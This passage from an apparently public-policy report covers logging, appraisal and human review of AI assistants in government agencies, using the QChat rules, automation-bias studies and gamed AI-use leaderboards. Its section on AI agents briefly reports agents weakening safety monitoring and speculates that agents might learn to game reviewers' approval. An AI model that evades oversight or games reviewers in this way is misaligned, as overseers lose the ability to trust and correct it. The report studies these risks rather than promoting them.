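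Critics also say that consultation takes too long. In the 2014 dispute, the union gave its final comments less than four months after the department first met with it, a short time compared with a five-year telephone contract. Canada's 180-day notice period would be a bigger obstacle for AI, because a vendor may replace a model twice a year, and an agency that had to give notice of each new version would be waiting almost constantly. The German approach suggests a solution, since a service agreement can set limits on use and let the agency update the software within them. For example, a clause barring managers from disciplining anyone on the basis of a model's score would apply to every version.

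*What Does Codetermination Do?*, a 2022 research review by Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer, found that co-determination had zero or small positive effects on wages, productivity and other outcomes. It therefore does not appear to do the economic damage its opponents predict. Most of the evidence comes from private companies, and much of it concerns workers' seats on company boards, so we can infer little from it about whether staff councils make monitoring in public offices less intrusive.

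Agencies could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing, for each monitoring system, the original proposal, the changes staff asked for, and the final design, with reasons for any requests they rejected. An outsider could then count how often consultation changed what a system records or how managers may use it. If the final designs nearly always matched the proposals, staff would have grounds to say that agencies had consulted them only for show.

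## What does this imply for overseeing work that people and AI do together?

To check what an AI assistant did, an agency usually has to read what its staff typed into it. Suppose the case worker at the imagined housing agency asks an assistant to draft a refusal letter, and the draft gives the tenant 14 days to appeal instead of 28. An auditor needs the whole conversation to find out whether the model invented the figure or took it from her instructions. That conversation also shows how many drafts she asked for and that she had to ask what "priority transfer" means.

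### What the log holds and who can read it

Queensland has published detailed rules for QChat, its AI assistant for state public servants. Early in the project, an official said that "it's logged" and "we can understand usage", according to iTnews' *QLD, SA governments back Azure OpenAI service in early GenAI experiments*.

Under the Queensland Government's *QChat Terms and Conditions of use*, the state keeps each conversation, both what the official enters and what the assistant returns, for at least six months. It also collects the official's name, email address and agency at sign-in. It deletes uploaded files when the conversation ends, so an auditor has to look elsewhere for the documents behind a draft. Officials may not enter anyone's personal information without any necessary consent, so the case worker would probably have to leave out the tenant's name and add it afterwards. The auditor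 would then need another way to match the conversation to the letter.

The agency can't protect its staff by keeping no log. The Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* tells public authorities to manage prompts, responses and processing steps as public records. The United States takes a looser approach. The National Archives advised agencies that staff who use AI for "personal convenience" don't have to follow record-keeping rules (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). That exempts an official who only wants to tidy her notes, but someone has to decide when her use of AI has become part of a decision.

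The state unit that runs QChat may use conversations to operate and improve the assistant. It may also give an agency "summary reporting statistics, insights and analysis" about an official's use. A separate clause covers "de-identified" statistics, which suggests that these reports don't have to be anonymous. Both the unit and the agency may use the data for "authorised and lawful compliance activities", such as answering a right-to-information request.

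The terms neither allow nor forbid using conversations in performance appraisal. A union could argue that appraisal is not a compliance activity. An agency could reply that the terms require officials to review every output before using it, and that checking whether they did is compliance. If the log showed that the case worker asked for 30 letters in 30 minutes, her manager might treat that as proof that she had not read them. Agencies may add their own terms, so each could settle the question. Otherwise staff have to rely on privacy law and their enterprise agreements, because Queensland has no workplace surveillance Act.

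Victoria's rules leave the same gap. Cenitex's *VicGov Chat Terms and Conditions of Use* (2025) sets a shorter minimum storage period of 30 days, treats conversations as public records and bans personal information altogether. It allows similar reports to agencies and similar compliance uses, but doesn't mention appraisal.

The federal government is still testing its assistant, GovAI Chat. A second trial started on 27 July 2026, according to GovAI, the government's site for the project, and the Department of Finance (2026) expected it to support up to 20,000 people. Staff activity is subject to "standard government audit and access logging requirements", and GovAI tells staff to treat the assistant like any other government computer system. Logs from such systems can lead to dismissal, as they did for the official in *Griffiths v Rose*. But the Privacy Act limits new uses of personal information,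 so an official who was told only about audits could argue that she did not expect the logs to be used to appraise her work.

### The reviewer and the clock

Governments usually promise that a person will check what AI produces. Services Australia does not use AI to process claims, and promises that people make the final decisions when AI assists with other work. QChat's terms make officials responsible for their conversations with it and for how they use the results. But officials need enough time to check drafts properly, and their agencies may be measuring how fast they work.

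Suppose an AI system drafts 100 letters a day and five of them contain a serious error. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors when spending six minutes on each letter, but 40 percent when spending two minutes.

| | Six minutes per letter | Two minutes per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 10 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Errors caught | 4 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 1 | 3 |
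| Letters reviewed per hour | 10 | 30 |
| Share of letters corrected | 4% | 2% |

The quick review saves 6 hours and 40 minutes a day but lets through two more errors, so the agency saves 3 hours and 20 minutes for each extra wrong letter. The quick review loses time overall if a wrong letter takes longer than that to correct, counting the time of appeal staff and tenants. A tenant who misses an appeal because of a wrong date could also lose her home.

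A dashboard of letters per hour would score the quick reviewer three times as high as the careful one. The correction rate is also misleading because a low rate, like a low rate of overturned decisions, can mean either an accurate model or careless reviewers. If the agency re-checked 100 randomly chosen approved letters a week, it would find about 12 errors in four weeks after quick reviews and about four after careful ones.

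*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test of a similar trade-off, with AI models reviewing drafts by other AI models. The researchers told the reviewing model to count each lookup of a fact as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worth doing if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were wrong (27 minutes divided by 600). The reviewers caught none of the faulty drafts without a lookup, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine.

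The researchers also told the reviewing model that 3 percent of drafts were wrong, instead of the true 30 percent. It then made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when given the true figure. People may behave differently, but an agency that advertises its assistant as 97 percent accurate may be discouraging its staff from checking. In another part of the test, a stronger model working alone did as well as a cheaper model plus a reviewer, at less than half the cost. An agency might therefore do better to buy a more accurate model than to add hurried checks to a weak one.

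If a two-minute target causes errors, an auditor relying on the log may blame the wrong person. The log would show that the case worker approved an incorrect letter, in breach of her duty to review it, but not that her manager expected 30 letters an hour. An agency that keeps logs for audit should store them with the targets and workloads that managers set.

### How well people check AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

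Time pressure had a less obvious effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to agree with the AI 67 times. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7 percent of all assessments. These harmful switches were about as common with time pressure as without it, but the errors were larger under pressure. The sample was too small for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that the letter example, with its fall from 80 to 40 percent, may be too pessimistic for experts who have already formed their own view.

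Experts may also be less prone to automation bias than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Several of the nine used online crowdworkers who had no stake in the task. All four studies without the bias used experts doing their usual kind of work, and evidence of the bias was much weaker in the other studies of that kind. Crowdworkers try to finish many tasks quickly, so they have little reason to check the AI's output. An expert official judged on letters per hour has a similar incentive.

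AI can also help people check documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing court cases in which the defendant never responded to the lawsuit. The assistant cited the passages it relied on, and people who used it were more accurate and 24 to 34 percent faster than people who worked without it. An assistant for letters could similarly show the section of the law that sets the appeal period next to the date in the draft.

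*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined how people check the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. People missed small errors with large effects when they had to read a long list of the agent's actions. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate. Asking reviewers whether they feel in control is therefore a poor test of oversight.

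Most experiments use artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), and few follow officials through an ordinary week of work.

### How often officials overrule software

Public agencies seldom publish how often their staff reject software recommendations. The closest figure comes from Sweden's public employment service, whose software predicts how soon a jobseeker will find work and recommends either a support programme or searching alone. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) analyses 130,705 decisions made by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job-search assistance, and they recorded 3,161 reasons. This count does not give an overall rejection rate, because they did not have to explain departures from other recommendations.

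Rambjer also estimated what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the software. An agency that gives support to those who need it most should leave people who find work easily to search alone. The employment rate among those left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' decisions than it would have been under the software's. Only 20 percent of caseworkers beat the software on this measure. But the software was not very good either. It classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random guessing. Caseworkers may also have had other aims, such as respecting what a jobseeker wanted. Rewarding staff for overruling the software would have made the results worse, while rewarding agreement would have discouraged them from using what they learned in the meeting.

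Evidence from American child protection suggests that discretion can work. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, workers could consult a risk score when deciding which families to investigate, but did not have to follow it. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions, and fewer children later went to hospital with conditions linked to maltreatment. In another American county, a technical fault let staff see the score in morning meetings but not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared about 130,000 observations and found that the score had modest effects that faded over time. Staff in these studies did not simply obey the software, though they were considering a risk score rather than a finished letter that needed only a signature.

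Requiring more work to reject a recommendation than to accept it can push staff towards accepting. Britain's Home Office uses a tool called IPIC that recommends action in immigration cases. According to the campaign group Privacy International, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject those they think inappropriate. It also described the tool as untrained, so by its account the software follows rules and is not AI, but the difference in effort would matter either way. An agency could even out the effort by asking for a short reason in a random tenth of acceptances. At one minute each, this would take someone who reviews 100 letters a day about ten minutes.

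### Staff measured on how much they use AI

Some employers have begun to measure both how much staff use AI and how well they check its output. Meta made AI use a formal part of performance reviews, affecting promotions and bonuses, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026).

Such measures are easy to game. By May 2026, Amazon employees had reportedly given the company's AI tool trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use, tokens being the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes (Roytburg 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon withdrew the leaderboard, and a senior vice president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" (The Decoder, *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*).

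A Meta employee built a similar ranking of about 85,000 workers, which recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is roughly 700 million per worker, far more than anyone could read, so the count is a poor measure of what people accomplished. Meta took the ranking down after press coverage. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reported that by June, AT&T and others were limiting staff use of AI because of the cost. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) described costs rising without a similar gain in productivity.

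These are private companies, most of which also sell or invest in AI. Governments seem to count use mainly across whole organisations. Global News reported that, according to internal Ontario government presentations, more than 15,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot each week, the highest use in Canada. The US General Services Administration studied how its staff used its chatbot, partly to speed up adoption, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Learning about GSA employees’ GenAI usage and support needs*. Australia's Department of Finance is developing "metrics for successful AI adoption and use" across the federal public service, which has promised tools to all staff in its AI plan.

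An agency-wide count of AI use can become a target for individuals if each branch has to report its share. A manager with a low figure may then ask who isn't using the assistant. The case worker could raise her count by asking it to reword an email ten times, while a colleague who used it once to catch a wrong appeal date would appear to be falling behind. Pressure to use AI may also push staff towards unsafe tools. In Canada, PSAC says some managers already encourage staff to use unvetted tools, even when this puts protected data at risk. Corrected decisions are again a better measure of whether AI helps than how often staff use it.

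### People and AI agents

AI agents can adapt to how they are measured, much as people do. If developers trained an agent on whether reviewers approved its letters, it might learn to write letters that look right on a two-minute read. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

An agency can monitor an AI agent far more heavily than it could decently monitor an employee. It can run the agent on the same case a hundred times, test it on invented tenants, record every file it opens and withdraw it overnight. Doing any of this to the case worker would intrude on her privacy, and posting her minutes on a whiteboard would humiliate her. She clearly has a claim to privacy and dignity, though philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could ever have one.

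Trust between staff and managers also goes both ways, so the case worker may hide a mistake from a supervisor she distrusts. A manager may come to rely on an agent because it has passed many tests, but the agent does not need to trust the agency to report an error. The agency can therefore lose information by monitoring staff heavily in a way that it would not by monitoring agents heavily.

An AI agent working for a case worker also logs her instructions, which makes it hard to monitor the agent without also monitoring her. The agency could store the agent's actions in full under a case number, and keep the link between case numbers and staff names in a separate file that only auditors can open. This would give her limited protection in a small office, where everyone knows who handles evictions.

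### Three ways to oversee shared work

Green (2022) argues that governments should not rely on individual reviewers to make algorithms safe. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and then get democratic approval. Under that rule, a housing agency would have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch before promising the public that human review works. It would still have to decide how to check the work afterwards.

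The agency could re-check a random sample of finished decisions without reading prompts or timing anyone. This tests what tenants receive, and it covers cases that neither the software nor the reviewer found suspicious. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, supports looking beyond flagged cases. If AI flagged only 60 percent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did when staff also did ordinary reviews. Even perfect detection did not reveal the types of error that the AI was unable to detect. But a sample doesn't show why an error happened, and it can easily miss a rare one. If one letter in 1,000 has a serious error, a sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one.

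Tracking every reviewer individually can identify any who may be approving everything unread, which an average can hide. Suppose ten reviewers each check 100 letters a day containing five errors. Nine of them miss one error each, and the tenth misses all five. The tenth is responsible for five of the 14 missed errors, and tenants have a strong interest in the agency finding out. Tracking also gives careful reviewers credit and can show each person which mistakes they tend to miss. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* already advises federal agencies to build usage monitoring into their existing rules. The Queensland Audit Office found that the state department responsible for AI policy has limited visibility of how agencies use AI and needs to monitor it.

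The auditors mainly want to know which agencies use AI and what risks they run, which does not require a file on each official. An agency could also find the tenth reviewer by linking each approved letter to the person who signed it, or by planting a few letters with known errors and removing them before any letters go out. Neither method requires reading what she typed to the assistant. If managers read every prompt, she may stop asking the assistant basic questions, or ask them on her own phone, where no auditor can see the answers. If they time each review, she can leave a letter open for six minutes while she does something else.

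**Separating audit logs from personnel files.** The agency keeps complete conversations, but only an audit team outside the case worker's line of management can open them, and only to investigate a complaint, an appeal or a fault in the AI. Auditors can fully investigate why the tenant received the wrong appeal date, and the case worker can ask the AI what "priority transfer" means without the question appearing in her appraisal. This seems the best default for conversations, with sampling as the routine check on decisions. The main drawback is that her manager may not learn about poor work that the auditors have seen. The agency could let auditors report her to her manager if they suspect serious misconduct or repeated failure to review the AI's work, as long as they include the evidence and she has a chance to reply.

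Staff may not believe a promise to keep AI monitoring separate from performance reviews. Amazon reportedly told employees that their AI use would not count in reviews, but several still thought their managers were watching it, as Roytburg noted. Access controls would be more convincing, especially if staff could check whether anyone had searched the logs for their names. The agency could also write the limit into its enterprise agreement, as Services Australia did with the number of calls its checkers may assess.
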